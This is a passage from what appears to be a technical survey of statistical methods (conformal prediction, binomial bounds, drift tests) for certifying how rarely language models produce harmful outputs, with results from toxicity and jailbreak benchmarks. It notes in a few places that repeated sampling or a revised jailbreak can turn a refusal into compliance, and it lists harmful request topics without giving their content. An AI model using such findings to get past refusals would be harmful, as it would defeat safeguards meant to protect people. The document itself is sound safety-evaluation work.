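where err_t is 1 if output t exceeded its bound and 0 otherwise. With a target α of 10% and a step γ of 0.02, a violation lowers α_t by 0.018, which raises the next bound, and an output within the bound raises α_t by 0.002.

After T outputs, the share of violations differs from α by at most

(max{α, 1 − α} + γ) / (Tγ).

This holds for every sequence of scores and every choice of weights, even if the model changes. If violations become too common, α_t falls below zero and the bound becomes infinite, so no violation can occur until α_t recovers.

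With a 99% target and γ = 0.02, it takes 5,050 outputs to guarantee that at most 2% of them were violations. A single violation at the starting level makes the bound infinite for at least the next 49 outputs. The guarantee applies to the average over the whole sequence, so it doesn't certify any particular bound or neighbourhood. The update responds to a harmful output only after the model has produced it.

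Opoku and Banahene tested the method on five kinds of synthetic stream and on toxicity scores. For the toxicity test, they had GPT-2 continue 4,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, arranged in blocks by the prompts' own toxicity. The 90% quantile of the continuations' scores was 0.004 in the least toxic block and 0.583 in the most toxic. The table gives the share of violations in the 150 outputs after each change of block or regime. The target was 10%.

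| Method | Synthetic streams | Toxicity scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bound from the first prompts | 80.2% | 14.4% |
| PromptShift-CRC without the update | 21.4% | 11.2% |
| Recent prompts with equal weights, plus the update | 8.8% | 10.0% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.0% | 9.5% |

Opoku and Banahene report that most of the improvement comes from the update. The similarity weights add little, and on the toxicity scores a longer window of equally weighted prompts did about as well as the full method. They had fixed the settings for the real outputs before seeing the results.

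The model and the classifier never changed during the toxicity test, so scores remained stable for each prompt and only the mix of prompts shifted. When the current prompt came from the most toxic block, the embedding kernel gave a prompt from that block only 1.03 times as much weight as a prompt from another block, so it hardly adjusted for the shift. Narrower kernels did distinguish between prompts, but they did not consistently improve the results.

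Distance from earlier prompts was also a poor warning sign of violations. On the toxicity scores, the prompts least similar to earlier ones had fewer violations than the rest. The study used small models and only one embedding model, so a better embedding might be more informative. Until someone shows that it is, developers shouldn't treat close embeddings as evidence of similar harm scores, or distant ones as a warning of violations.

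### Testing for a change

Rerunning old prompts is the most direct test of score stability. The developer runs the current system on the calibration prompts that rejection sampling kept, scores the new outputs, and compares each prompt's new score with its old one. Because the prompts are identical, errors in the weights can't explain a difference.

The comparison needs a threshold chosen before calibration, such as 0.5. The largest calibration score would not work, because no old output lies above it and every crossing would be upwards. If nothing has changed, a prompt is as likely to cross the threshold upwards as downwards, so if five prompts cross, all five would cross upwards only 3.1% of the time. In the best case, where all crossings are upwards, detecting a rise of one percentage point in the share of outputs above the threshold with 80% probability takes about 670 prompts. With the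 400 prompts that rejection sampling keeps from the pool, the smallest rise the developer could detect with that probability is about 1.7 points.

The developer can't detect a change in what users ask by rerunning old prompts, so they also need to score outputs from current traffic. Pournaderi's method compares weighted score distributions at all thresholds at once but, as noted earlier, is insensitive to rare outputs. *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) ranks each new score among the calibration scores and combines the ranks. This test detects a general rise in the scores well, but the average rank barely changes if 1% of outputs jump from typical scores to the top of the scale. Detecting that jump would take roughly 20,000 new outputs, even with unlimited calibration scores.

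Counting the outputs above B is much more efficient. The developer applies rejection sampling to current traffic, scores the outputs for the prompts it keeps, and tests whether more than 1% of them exceed B. If the true share has risen to 2%, an increase equal to α, about 900 scored outputs give an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. If rejection sampling keeps 4% of prompts, the developer has to embed about 22,500 prompts to get those 900 outputs.

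A non-significant result isn't enough to show that the bound still holds, which takes the same evidence as a new certificate, such as 299 fresh outputs with none above B. But if B is the largest of 299 calibration scores and the scores are continuous, the largest of all 598 is equally likely to be a calibration score or a fresh one, so the old bound would fail this check half the time even if nothing had changed. After a known change, such as a model update, computing a new bound from the 299 fresh scores makes more sense than testing the old one.

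Tests are more useful for changes the developer doesn't know about, such as a silent update by a model provider. Repeating an ordinary 5% test every week would give at least one false alarm in 93% of years. A betting test like the earlier one avoids this. The gambler again starts with one unit, doubles the capital whenever an output exceeds B, and multiplies it by 0.99 otherwise (more exactly, by 0.98/0.99). If at most 1% of outputs exceed B, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the monitoring continues. If the share rises to 2%, the capital reaches 20 after roughly 850 outputs on average, so continuous monitoring costs about as much as a single fixed test. (The sample sizes for these tests are calculations and not published results.)

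## From the neighbourhood to the target prompt itself

Every weighted bound so far, with or without a margin for change, applies to an average over a neighbourhood of prompts. But the developer started with one prompt, and the model's answers to that prompt can be far worse than its answers to the neighbouring ones.

In the earlier example, the wording that always got the worst answer could be the target itself. Even with the highest possible kernel value, one of the 200 rewordings has only 0.25% of the total weight in the pool of 10,000. The neighbourhood's 99% bound can therefore correctly be 0.03 even if every answer to the target scores 1.0.

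If the target makes up a share s of the neighbourhood, a valid 99% bound for the neighbourhood still allows the target's outputs to exceed it with probability up to 0.01/s. This limit is at most 5% only if the target makes up at least a fifth of the neighbourhood. When s is 1% or less, the bound doesn't limit the target's outputs.

### Why no method can cover every prompt

A stronger guarantee would hold at each prompt separately:

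P(next score > B(x) | prompt = x) ≤ α for every x.

Hore and Barber cite proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that guaranteeing a nontrivial bound for a single input is impossible without assumptions about the score distribution. The proofs concern continuous inputs, where no single input has positive probability.

The intuition is the same as for unknown covariate shifts, except that the harm is now in a region the calibration set happens to miss. Suppose a second model differs from a harmless one only in a tiny region of prompts, where every answer scores 1.0. If the source produces a prompt from that region once in ten million draws, a calibration set of 10,000 misses the region 99.9% of the time, and the developer sees the same data for both models. For the second model, a valid 99% bound inside the region must equal 1.0 in at least 99% of calibration sets. For the harmless model,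 it must therefore equal 1.0 there in at least 98.9% of them. The region could be anywhere, and it could be even smaller, so the bound must be 1.0 for almost every prompt and almost every calibration set.

Prompts are finite strings of text, so the proofs don't strictly apply to them. If the target's exact wording appears often enough in the calibration set, the developer can use the scores for that wording alone. But if one request in a million uses that wording, the developer needs about 299 million requests to collect the 299 scores for a high-confidence 99% bound. The argument about gaps still applies to any wording that the calibration set lacks.

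Weaker guarantees can fail for the same reason. One example is a bound that holds on average over each set in some collection, such as every ball of a given radius. Hore and Barber cite a 2021 result by Barber and colleagues that this too is impossible if the collection's Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is too large. That dimension is the size of the largest group of points that the collection's sets can divide in every possible way. Useful methods therefore restrict the sets or the reweightings, or assume something about the scores.

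### Centring the kernel on each new prompt

Localised conformal prediction (Guan, 2023) gives each new prompt its own bound. In its simplest form, it centres a kernel on the new prompt and computes the weighted conformal bound from nearby calibration scores. The bound can be high where the model tends to give harmful answers and low elsewhere.

Hore and Barber explain that a bound built with a kernel centred on x can fail because its guarantee is for a random prompt similar to x, while the next output comes from x itself. Guan proved that the share of next outputs within this bound, averaged over all traffic, can be arbitrarily far above or below the target share.

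Suppose one vague question about cleaning makes up 20% of traffic, and eight specific questions make up 10% each. Each specific question is within the kernel's radius of the vague one but not of the other specific ones. The vague question never draws a harmful answer, while each specific question draws one 2.4% of the time. Around a specific question, the vague one supplies two thirds of the weight, so only 0.8% of the weighted outputs are harmful and the 99% bound stays low. But because specific questions make up 80% of traffic, about 1.9% of next outputs exceed their bounds when the calibration set is large, nearly twice the 1% allowed.

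To correct the average, Guan's full method computes a local quantile around every prompt, including the new one, and adjusts the quantile level until the required share of all scores lies within their own local quantiles. This adjustment restores the guarantee over all traffic. In the example, raising the level to just above 99.2% is enough. However, Hore and Barber know of no distribution-free proof that the method also works locally.

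### A random centre

Hore and Barber's own method, randomly localised conformal prediction, moves the kernel's centre:

1. Draw a random point x̃ near the new prompt x, from the density k(x, ·).
2. Give each calibration prompt a weight proportional to k(xᵢ, x̃), and the new prompt a weight proportional to k(x, x̃).
3. Compute the weighted conformal bound from these weights.

The point x̃ lies in embedding space and need not correspond to any real text. The kernel must be scaled so that k(x, ·) is a probability density for every x.

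The proof reverses the order of the draws by conditioning on x̃ first. By Bayes' rule, the new prompt given x̃ is distributed like a source prompt reweighted by k(·, x̃). The weights in step 2 are correct for exactly this covariate shift, so the theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues applies for every x̃, and therefore also on average over x̃. In the example, the method picks the centre at random from the new question and the questions within its radius. Wherever the centre falls, specific questions get more than two thirds of the weight, so more than 1% of the weighted outputs are harmful and the bound rises to cover them.

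The method also has a proved local guarantee. Take any ball of radius r in the embedding space, and a box kernel with a radius h of at most r/2. For new prompts inside the ball,

P(next score ≤ B) ≥ 1 − α − P(outer shell) / P(ball),

where the outer shell is the part of the ball within 2h of its surface. The loss comes from prompts near the surface, because their random centres can draw on calibration prompts outside the ball. If the prompts are spread evenly over a ball with D dimensions, the loss is at most

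1 − (1 − 2h/r)^D.

For a 99% bound this loss has to be very small, which requires a tiny kernel. Even in two dimensions, the developer would need over 100 million scored prompts in the ball to get a finite bound with a proved 99% guarantee for that ball. If the developer had chosen the ball in advance, 99 scored prompts inside it would be enough for the unweighted next-output rule. Both figures are calculated from the theorems and are not published results. The theorem is valuable because it covers every ball at once, including balls nobody had in mind during calibration, but a developer with one fixed target doesn't need that coverage.

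The method does better in experiments than this worst case suggests. Hore and Barber ran simulations with a 90% target, 2,000 calibration points and up to 50 dimensions, and chose bandwidths that kept the effective sample size at 50. They measured coverage separately inside and outside a sphere that contained half of the points. Except in the lowest dimensions, the random method missed the target by about one percentage point in each half, and Guan's by about three. On measurements of 4,177 abalones, a kind of shellfish, the random method's coverage was nearly equal for males, females and infants, while Guan's varied widely for some prediction models. But these groups are large, and accurate coverage is much easier to achieve over half of a population than over the prompts near a single target.

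### Guarantees over a class of reweightings

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, start from a different way of writing the impossible guarantee. A bound B(x) that is exceeded with probability exactly α at every prompt satisfies

E[f(X) · (1{S > B(X)} − α)] = 0

for every function f of the prompt, and the reverse is also true. Each non-negative f amounts to a reweighting of the source, just like a kernel. Requiring the equation for every f is hopeless, so Gibbs and colleagues require it only for functions in a chosen class F.

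The choice of F determines the guarantee. If F contains only constants, the guarantee is the ordinary one for the next output. If F contains an indicator for each of several topics and the weighted sums of those indicators, the guarantee holds within every topic, even when topics overlap. A developer can also include Gaussian kernels around several targets, so that the guarantee holds over the neighbourhood of each target.

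To compute the bound, the method fits a function g from F to the scores by quantile regression. For a 99% bound, the regression charges 99 times as much for each point by which g falls below a score as for each point by which g lies above one. At the best fit, a small change to g in the direction of any f in F can't reduce the total cost. Apart from scores that lie exactly on g, this means that

Σ f(xᵢ) · (1{Sᵢ > g(xᵢ)} − α) = 0.

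This is the required equation, with a sum over the data in place of the average. The fit includes the new prompt, with a guess in place of its unknown score, and the bound is the largest guess that doesn't exceed the fitted value at that prompt. Because the new pair is exchangeable with the calibration pairs, the equation also holds on average for the new pair alone. A randomised version of the method makes the equation exact.

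Without the randomisation, the bound is conservative. For a group G among m groups, coverage exceeds the target by at most

m / ((n + 1) · P(G)).

With 10,000 calibration prompts, 20 groups and a group that makes up 2% of traffic, this limit is 10 percentage points. A 99% bound is only one point below 100% coverage, so the formula doesn't rule out a bound of 1.0. When F is too rich for exact coverage, Gibbs and colleagues estimate how far coverage will be from the target for each reweighting.

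For a short, fixed list of targets, a developer could compute a separate weighted bound for each one. The regression is more useful when a new prompt might belong to several groups, because it gives one bound that is valid for all of them. But for a kernel in F, the guarantee still averages over the kernel's neighbourhood, so the bound can miss a harmful target whose neighbours are harmless. The guarantee also averages over calibration sets.

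### Filtering answers from language models

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) applied the regression to false claims. Their system splits a model's answer into claims, gives each a confidence score, and removes those below a threshold that depends on the prompt. The aim is to leave no false claims, or at most a chosen number, with a stated probability.

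In one test, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, who were grouped by how often readers viewed those pages. With a single threshold for everyone, coverage varied with a person's popularity. The regression gave accurate coverage in every group, including one with only 1.5% of the people, by removing more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones.

On medical questions, the filter had to remove most claims to guarantee accuracy at the 90% level. It kept 24% of claims on average with a standard confidence score, and 39% with a score optimised for this purpose. Cherian and colleagues therefore let the guaranteed probability vary by question, so that most answers kept at least 70% of their claims. The stated probabilities then ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the measured ones well. A harm bound could vary in the same way, with a 99% bound where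 scored prompts are plentiful and a 95% bound where they are scarce.

Their theorem covers any loss that is zero for an empty answer and never rises when the filter removes a claim. They mention toxic content as a possible use, but harm ratings may not meet the second condition. For example, removing the safety warning from an answer about mixing cleaners makes the answer more dangerous.

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) uses the same regression to select among several answers to one question. Llama-3-8B wrote five answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The goal was to keep at least one correct answer for 95% of problems. The threshold was a quadratic function of estimated difficulty.

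| Method | Coverage overall | Coverage in the worst of five difficulty groups |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all problems | 95.1% | 79.9% |
| Threshold fitted to difficulty, without the conformal correction | 94.9% | 88.5% |
| Threshold fitted to difficulty, with the correction | 94.8% | 88.5% |

The fitted threshold helped considerably, but the worst group was still well below 95%. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers quadratic functions of difficulty and not the five groups themselves. On this benchmark the improvement came from fitting the threshold, since the correction needed for the proof made no difference to the worst group. Ye and colleagues also prove a high-confidence version, but its guarantee is again an average over all prompts.

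### Assuming that scores change smoothly

A developer can reach the target itself with the kind of smoothness assumption used for domain-shift-aware conformal prediction. Here it is enough that, for every threshold t and every prompt x near the target,

|P(S ≤ t | x) − P(S ≤ t | x0)| ≤ L · d(x, x0),

where d is the distance between embeddings. Within a radius h, the neighbourhood's share of scores at or below t then differs from the target's by at most Lh. A high-confidence bound on the neighbourhood's quantile at level τ + Lh is therefore also a bound on the target's quantile at level τ. This is the earlier margin for change with ε = Lh. With a graded kernel, the margin is L times the average distance from the target.

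A small radius needs only a small margin but contains few prompts. If the source's prompts are spread evenly in D directions around the target, the number within the radius is proportional to h^D. The minimum number for 95% confidence is about 3/(α − Lh). The radius that requires the smallest calibration set overall is the one with

Lh = α · D/(D + 1).

With ten directions, smoothness takes up ten elevenths of the 1% allowance. The developer has to certify the 99.91% quantile, which takes about 3,300 prompts within the radius instead of 299. If L is 0.1, the radius is 0.09, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.996. If L is 1, the similarity is 0.99996, and hardly any two different wordings would be that close. (These are calculations under the stated assumptions, not published results.)

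The developer can't learn L from the calibration set without further assumptions, because the scores could jump in any gap between the calibration prompts. The developer could run pairs of similar prompts many times and compare how often their outputs exceed a threshold, but telling a rate of 1% from a rate of 2% with 80% probability takes about 1,800 outputs per prompt. Even then, the steepest change among the tested pairs is only a lower bound on L. Jailbreaks are a reason for caution, since a short addition to a prompt can turn a refusal into a full answer.

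A developer who can run prompts thousands of times to estimate L can also run the target prompt. Smoothness is therefore most useful when the target can't be run, for instance when the scores come from a model that is no longer available.

### Running the target prompt many times

Language models usually sample their outputs, so one prompt can produce many different answers. The developer can send the target prompt 299 times, each time in a new conversation, and score the outputs. The largest score is a 95%-confidence upper bound on the target's own 99% quantile. This method needs no embeddings, weights or smoothness assumption. The impossibility results concern prompts with no scores of their own, so they don't apply here.

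The bound applies only to the exact wording the developer ran. To bound each of the 200 rewordings separately, with 95% confidence that all 200 bounds hold, the developer would need 826 outputs per wording, or 165,200 in total. A program could do this, though it would be expensive, and it would reveal a single wording that always produces the worst answer.

Nazeri and colleagues tested this kind of bound on four prompts. For each prompt they tried ten combinations of temperature and the number of candidate words the model could choose from. They generated up to 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per combination and checked the outputs for harm by searching for forbidden terms or using another test. No sample was harmful, so the lower end of every 95% Clopper–Pearson interval was zero.

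| Request | Model | Upper limits on the probability of harm | Highest sound lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive, for peaceful use | Phi-4 | 25–28% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 3.8–5.2% | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 9.2–9.4% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Ways to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.6–11.9% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

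The upper limits are high because 1,000 tokens are enough for only about 11 to 95 complete answers, a range inferred from the limits themselves. This interval needs 368 answers to give an upper limit of 1%.

The last column comes from a method that searches for harmful answers instead of waiting for them to appear. Nazeri and colleagues treat all possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds one token. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. The total probability of the harmful answers found is a lower bound on the true probability of harm. This bound is "sound", meaning that it holds with certainty rather than with 95% confidence, provided the test for harm is correct.

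To find harmful branches quickly, the search compares the model's internal activations with a direction computed from 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers. A poor direction weakens the bound but can't make it wrong. The method needs access to the model's internals and assumes that a harmful beginning stays harmful whatever follows. That assumption would not hold for a judge that gives a lower score when an answer ends with a warning.

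A positive lower bound proves that the model can produce a harmful answer to that prompt, but in these experiments the lower bound is at least 10,000 times smaller than the upper bound. In principle the tree also gives a sound upper bound, which is 1 minus the total probability of the answers already found harmless. But long answers can vary in so many ways that the answers found would usually account for very little of the probability, so this bound would usually be close to 1.

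### How many outputs before an unsafe one

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, ask how many answers a user can generate before the first unsafe one appears. They want a lower bound on T, the position of that first unsafe answer in the sequence. The bound should be correct for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%, with high confidence over the calibration data.

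For a well-behaved model, T may be in the millions, and nobody can afford to wait that long for every prompt. Davidov and colleagues borrow a solution from medical statistics, where a trial often ends while some patients are still alive. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict, from the prompt alone, how many answers a user can generate before an unsafe one is likely.
2. Give each calibration prompt a limit on the number of answers, chosen from its text before generating any of them, so that the expected total stays within a budget.
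3. Generate answers until one is unsafe or the prompt reaches its limit.
4. Use the results to adjust the predictions until the estimated share of prompts that fail too early is at most 10%.

A prompt is informative about a predicted bound only if its limit is at least as high as the prediction. The method therefore weights each informative prompt by 1 divided by the probability of receiving such a limit. The developer sets the limits, so these weights are known exactly, unlike weights from a classifier. Unlike the binomial rule, the method allows the answers to one prompt to depend on each other, as they do when an attacker revises a jailbreak after each refusal.

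The proved guarantee falls short of the chosen share by up to

√((2γ² + 5) · ln(1/δ) / n),

where γ is the largest weight and n is the number of calibration prompts. With 10,000 prompts, 95% confidence and the smallest possible γ, which is 1, the shortfall is 4.6 percentage points, so a 90% target becomes a guarantee of 85.4%. With γ = 10, the shortfall is 25 points. Reducing it to half a point would take about 840,000 prompts even with γ = 1, so the theorem is of little use at the 99% level. Davidov and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.2 on RealToxicityPrompts and report more informative bounds than simpler ways of dividing the budget gave.

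Each prompt gets its own number, but the guarantee is still an average over prompts, and the 10% of prompts where it fails could all be requests about household chemicals. For a single target, the developer can run the prompt repeatedly and apply the binomial rule, since a limit on the unsafe rate also limits the risk from a given number of independent retries.

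## Sampled outputs and imperfect harm ratings

Running one prompt hundreds of times gives a bound on the answers to that exact wording. The neighbourhood bounds instead use one scored output from each of many prompts, and they assume the judge's score is correct. A developer who reports such a bound has to know how it treats randomness in the outputs and errors by the judge.

### What the quantile ranges over

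Each calibration score comes from two random draws, first a prompt from the neighbourhood and then an output from the model. The 99% quantile is taken over both draws. Suppose that with one model, every prompt has a 0.9% chance of drawing the worst possible answer, scored 1.0, and all other answers score 0.03. With a second model, 0.9% of the prompts always draw the worst answer and the rest always draw an answer scored 0.03. Both models have a 99% quantile of 0.03, and one output per calibration prompt isn't enough to distinguish them.

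The difference matters to users who regenerate answers. If the developer generates ten outputs per prompt and records the highest score, 8.6% of prompts reach 1.0 with the first model and 0.9% with the second. The 99% quantile of these worst-of-ten scores is therefore 1.0 for the first model but remains 0.03 for the second. The worst-of-ten score is a stricter measure and suits a product that shows several drafts. Averaging the ten scores would be a mistake, because one answer scored 1.0 and nine scored 0 average only 0.1.

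To bound the worst-of-ten quantile, the developer keeps only the highest of each prompt's ten scores and applies the binomial rule to the prompts. This takes 299 prompts, or 2,990 outputs. Alternatively, the developer can bound the 99.9% quantile of single outputs, since the worst of ten exceeds a threshold at most ten times as often as one output does. This takes 2,995 prompts with one output each. Both methods use nearly the same number of outputs, but sampling ten per prompt requires far fewer prompts near the target.

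### Why repeats are not extra prompts

Suppose a developer has 30 prompts, generates ten outputs for each, and applies the binomial rule as if the 300 scores were independent. If 2% of prompts always produce a harmful answer, 55% of 30-prompt calibration sets will include none of them, so the bound will fail 55% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 300 different prompts, it would fail 0.2% of the time.

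Let r(x) be the probability that an output for prompt x scores above a threshold t. With K prompts and m outputs for each, the observed share above t has variance

(Var[r(X)] + E[r(X)(1 − r(X))]/m) / K.

Sampling more outputs per prompt reduces only the second term. For a fixed total number of outputs, the variance is lowest with one output per prompt, so sampling a prompt more than once makes sense mainly when prompts are scarce.

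Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, studied the same problem for repeated measurements on people. Their simplest solution picks one measurement per person at random, which restores independence but discards most of the data. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, keep everything. In their method, hierarchical conformal prediction, each output of prompt i gets the share

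1 / ((K + 1)mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the number of outputs for that prompt, and the remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to infinity. Each prompt therefore has the same total share, however many outputs it has. The next-output guarantee holds at every sample size, but a finite 99% bound still takes 99 prompts.

Lee and colleagues compared four methods in 500 simulations with an 80% target. They used half the groups to fit a model and the other half for calibration.

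| Method | Coverage, 20 groups of 2 | Coverage, 100 groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One random measurement per group | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| Average of the groups' distributions, no share at infinity | 76.6% | 79.5% |
| A bound within each group, then a bound across groups | 89.4% | 96.3% |
| Hierarchical conformal prediction | 85.5% | 81.3% |

Across simulations with 100 groups, the standard deviation of coverage was about 5.6 percentage points when the method used one measurement per group, compared with 3.1 for hierarchical conformal prediction (calculated from the published standard errors).

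The number of outputs sampled for a prompt may depend on the prompt but not on the outputs' scores. A developer who regenerates only after seeing a harmful answer reduces that answer's weight and improperly lowers the bound. With a graded kernel, each output's weight is its prompt's kernel value divided by the number of outputs for that prompt. *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025) combines weights and groups in this way for a different task, using one random observation per group.

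For the high-confidence guarantee, the developer can pick one output per prompt and apply the binomial rule, or use every output in the betting test. The test then replaces 1{S > t} with the share of the prompt's outputs above t, which has the same expected value and also lies between 0 and 1. In the pool of 10,000 prompts, a single high-scoring rewording wiped out the gambler's capital at the full stake. With ten outputs per prompt, a rewording with one high score in ten lowers the final capital by only 10%, so t can pass with up to nine such rewordings. A rewording whose ten outputs all exceed t still wipes out the capital. (These are calculations for this example.)

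Repeated sampling also allows a stronger guarantee. If r(x) is the probability that an output for prompt x exceeds the bound t, two independent outputs both exceed it with probability r(x)². Lee and colleagues use this to limit the average of r(x)² to α², which they call second-moment coverage. At α = 1%, at most one prompt in 10,000 could always produce outputs above the bound, instead of one in 100. But a finite bound would require at least 9,999 prompts.

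### How much one output can mislead

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often a model changes its decision on the same harmful request. Larsen tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 requests from HarmBench and a similar benchmark, AdvBench. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request's stability index is the share of its 20 answers with the most common label, and Larsen counts the request as unstable if its index is below 0.8.

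When Llama 3.1 70B judged the answers from Llama 3.1 8B, 14.3% of the requests were unstable, and 32% changed label at least once. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the same answers, 10.4% of the requests were unstable, and across the four models the figure ranged from 6.7% to 12.0%. Some of the instability comes from mixing temperatures. At a fixed temperature of 1.0, between 12.6% and 23.6% of requests changed label across the five seeds, depending on the model.

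A single answer from Llama 3.1 8B had the same label as the majority of its 20 answers for 92.5% of requests. This figure understates how often a single answer misses rare harm, because a request that the model refuses 17 times and fully answers three times counts as a refusal. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, at least one of the 20 answers complied fully. For these combinations, the median expected number of attempts before full compliance was two.

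One refusal is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is safe. But unstable answers don't invalidate a neighbourhood bound with one output per prompt, because the binomial rule treats each output as random. The rates may be very different near a particular target. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

### Ratings on a five-point scale

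Human raters often use whole numbers from 1 to 5, so the quantile can only be one of five values. Suppose a neighbourhood has these ratings:

| Rating | Share of outputs | Share rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 6% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0% |

The 99% quantile is 4. It would stay at 4 if the share of 5s tripled, but would fall to 3 if 0.5% of outputs moved from 4 to 3. The developer can provide more information by reporting an upper limit on the share of outputs above each rating. This requires four limits, so each gets a quarter of δ. With 400 kept prompts and no output rated 5, the developer could report with 95% overall confidence that these raters would give a 5 to at most 1.1% of outputs, along with similar limits for the lower ratings.

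Ties make the bound conservative. In the example, a bound of 4 covers 99.7% of outputs, although the developer asked for 99%. The confidence is also higher than stated, because the largest of 299 ratings falls below 4 in only 1.1% of calibration sets, compared with 5% for continuous scores. *Conformal Cascade* (2026), which uses a score with 17 possible values, reports the same effect, with experimental error rates sometimes below the allowed level.

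Randomisation can remove the excess coverage. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes a weighted conformal rule that draws a random number for each prediction. In a large sample from this neighbourhood, such a rule would set the bound to 3 about 58% of the time and to 4 otherwise, so that exactly 1% of outputs exceed the bound on average. The rule doesn't suit a developer who wants one fixed bound, because 1.5% of outputs exceed 3, more than the 1% allowed.

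A language model used as a judge can provide finer information because it assigns a probability to each possible rating. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses these probabilities to compute conformal intervals for ratings from 1 to 5. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) does so for several judges and optionally widens the intervals to include neighbouring whole numbers. An upper limit is valid without this widening, since a true rating that is a whole number and at most 3.4 is also at most 3.

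### The judge's score and actual harm

Every bound so far applies to the judge's score. If the judge gives a low harm score to dangerous instructions written in polite language, the bound can be correct while the outputs are harmful.

Larsen's two judges agreed on 89.1% of 35,005 answers from two models. Much of that agreement was on clear refusals. The Llama judge labelled 5.6% of the answers as full compliance, and Claude labelled 8.3%. On this three-step scale, the 94% quantile is therefore partial compliance by the Llama judge's labels and full compliance by Claude's.

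A judge can also give identical answers different labels. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer across all five seeds at temperature 0, but Claude, the judge, labeled those answers inconsistently for nine of the requests. This noise doesn't invalidate a bound on the judge's score if the judge scores future outputs in the same way, but it makes the model look less stable than it is.

The most direct solution is to have people rate the calibration outputs. Rating 299 outputs, the usual minimum, gives a 95%-confidence bound on the 99% quantile of human ratings. Scores from a machine judge can't lower this minimum without an assumption about the judge. If slightly more than 1% of outputs are harmful and the judge can't distinguish them from the rest, only human raters can find them. Human raters also make mistakes, so the bound applies to their ratings and not to the harm itself.

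### Conformal Tail Risk Control

A judge can still be useful as a filter. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use human ratings to decide how strict the filter has to be:

1. Generate a set of candidate outputs for each calibration prompt, and have people and the machine score all of them.
2. For each possible cutoff c, keep the candidates whose machine score is below c.
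3. Record the worst human rating among the kept candidates, or zero if none remain, since the model would then decline to answer.
4. Choose the loosest cutoff for which an upper limit on the chosen risk measure stays below the target, both there and at every stricter cutoff.

The method reduces each prompt's candidates to one number, so it doesn't count several candidates from one prompt as independent prompts. It also works no matter how much the machine and human scores disagree, although a poor judge leads to a strict cutoff, so the model discards more outputs.

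The risk measure can be a quantile or a weighted average of quantiles, such as the average over the worst tenth of ratings. Chen and colleagues estimate it with an L-statistic, a weighted sum of the sorted ratings. For the worst tenth of 6,000 ratings, the top 600 get a weight of 1/600 each and the others get zero. The upper limit is

estimate + z · σ̂/√n,

where σ̂ is an estimated standard deviation and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence.

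Chen and colleagues promise a finite-sample guarantee in their introduction, but their theorem for the L-statistic is asymptotic. It guarantees a confidence level of at least 1 − δ only in the limit, as the number of prompts goes to infinity. It also assumes continuous ratings, which rules out a five-point scale. Chen and colleagues give two more conservative finite-sample alternatives, based on bands of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Berk–Jones types.

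They tested all three versions on Llama 2 7B with 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, using 60% for calibration. On the held-out prompts, each version kept the average over the worst half, quarter and tenth of ratings below its target. The L-statistic came closest to the targets and needed the fewest generated outputs, and its advantage was larger for the more extreme averages. The filter discarded fewer outputs when the two scores were more strongly correlated.

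The "human" ratings in this experiment came from the Detoxify classifier, not from people, and the machine scores came from versions of Detoxify retrained on biased data. A later paper on sequential decisions, *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026), makes the same kind of substitution. Chen and colleagues also averaged the L-statistic results over only 15 random splits, too few to check a 5% failure rate, and tested no quantile above 90%.

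The suggested deployment rule generates outputs until one passes the filter, but the theorem covers choosing from a candidate set like those in calibration and refusing if no candidate passes. Unlimited attempts can produce a harmful answer to a prompt that counted as a refusal during calibration.

For a single quantile, the developer can avoid the asymptotic step with the binomial rule. Starting with the strictest cutoff, the developer counts the prompts whose worst kept candidate has a human rating above the harm limit, then repeats this at looser cutoffs until the count is too high. This version allows ties and, after rejection sampling, applies to the target's neighbourhood. Chen and colleagues mention reweighting for shifted prompts only as a possible extension. The human ratings would be expensive, because 299 prompts with 32 candidates each require 9,568 ratings.

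### Combining a few reliable scores with many cheap ones

Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *QuEst*, use cheap scores to make an estimate more precise. The developer has n outputs with both reliable and cheap scores, and N more with only cheap ones. For a quantile or an average of quantiles, the estimate is

reliable(n) + λ · [cheap(N) − cheap(n)],

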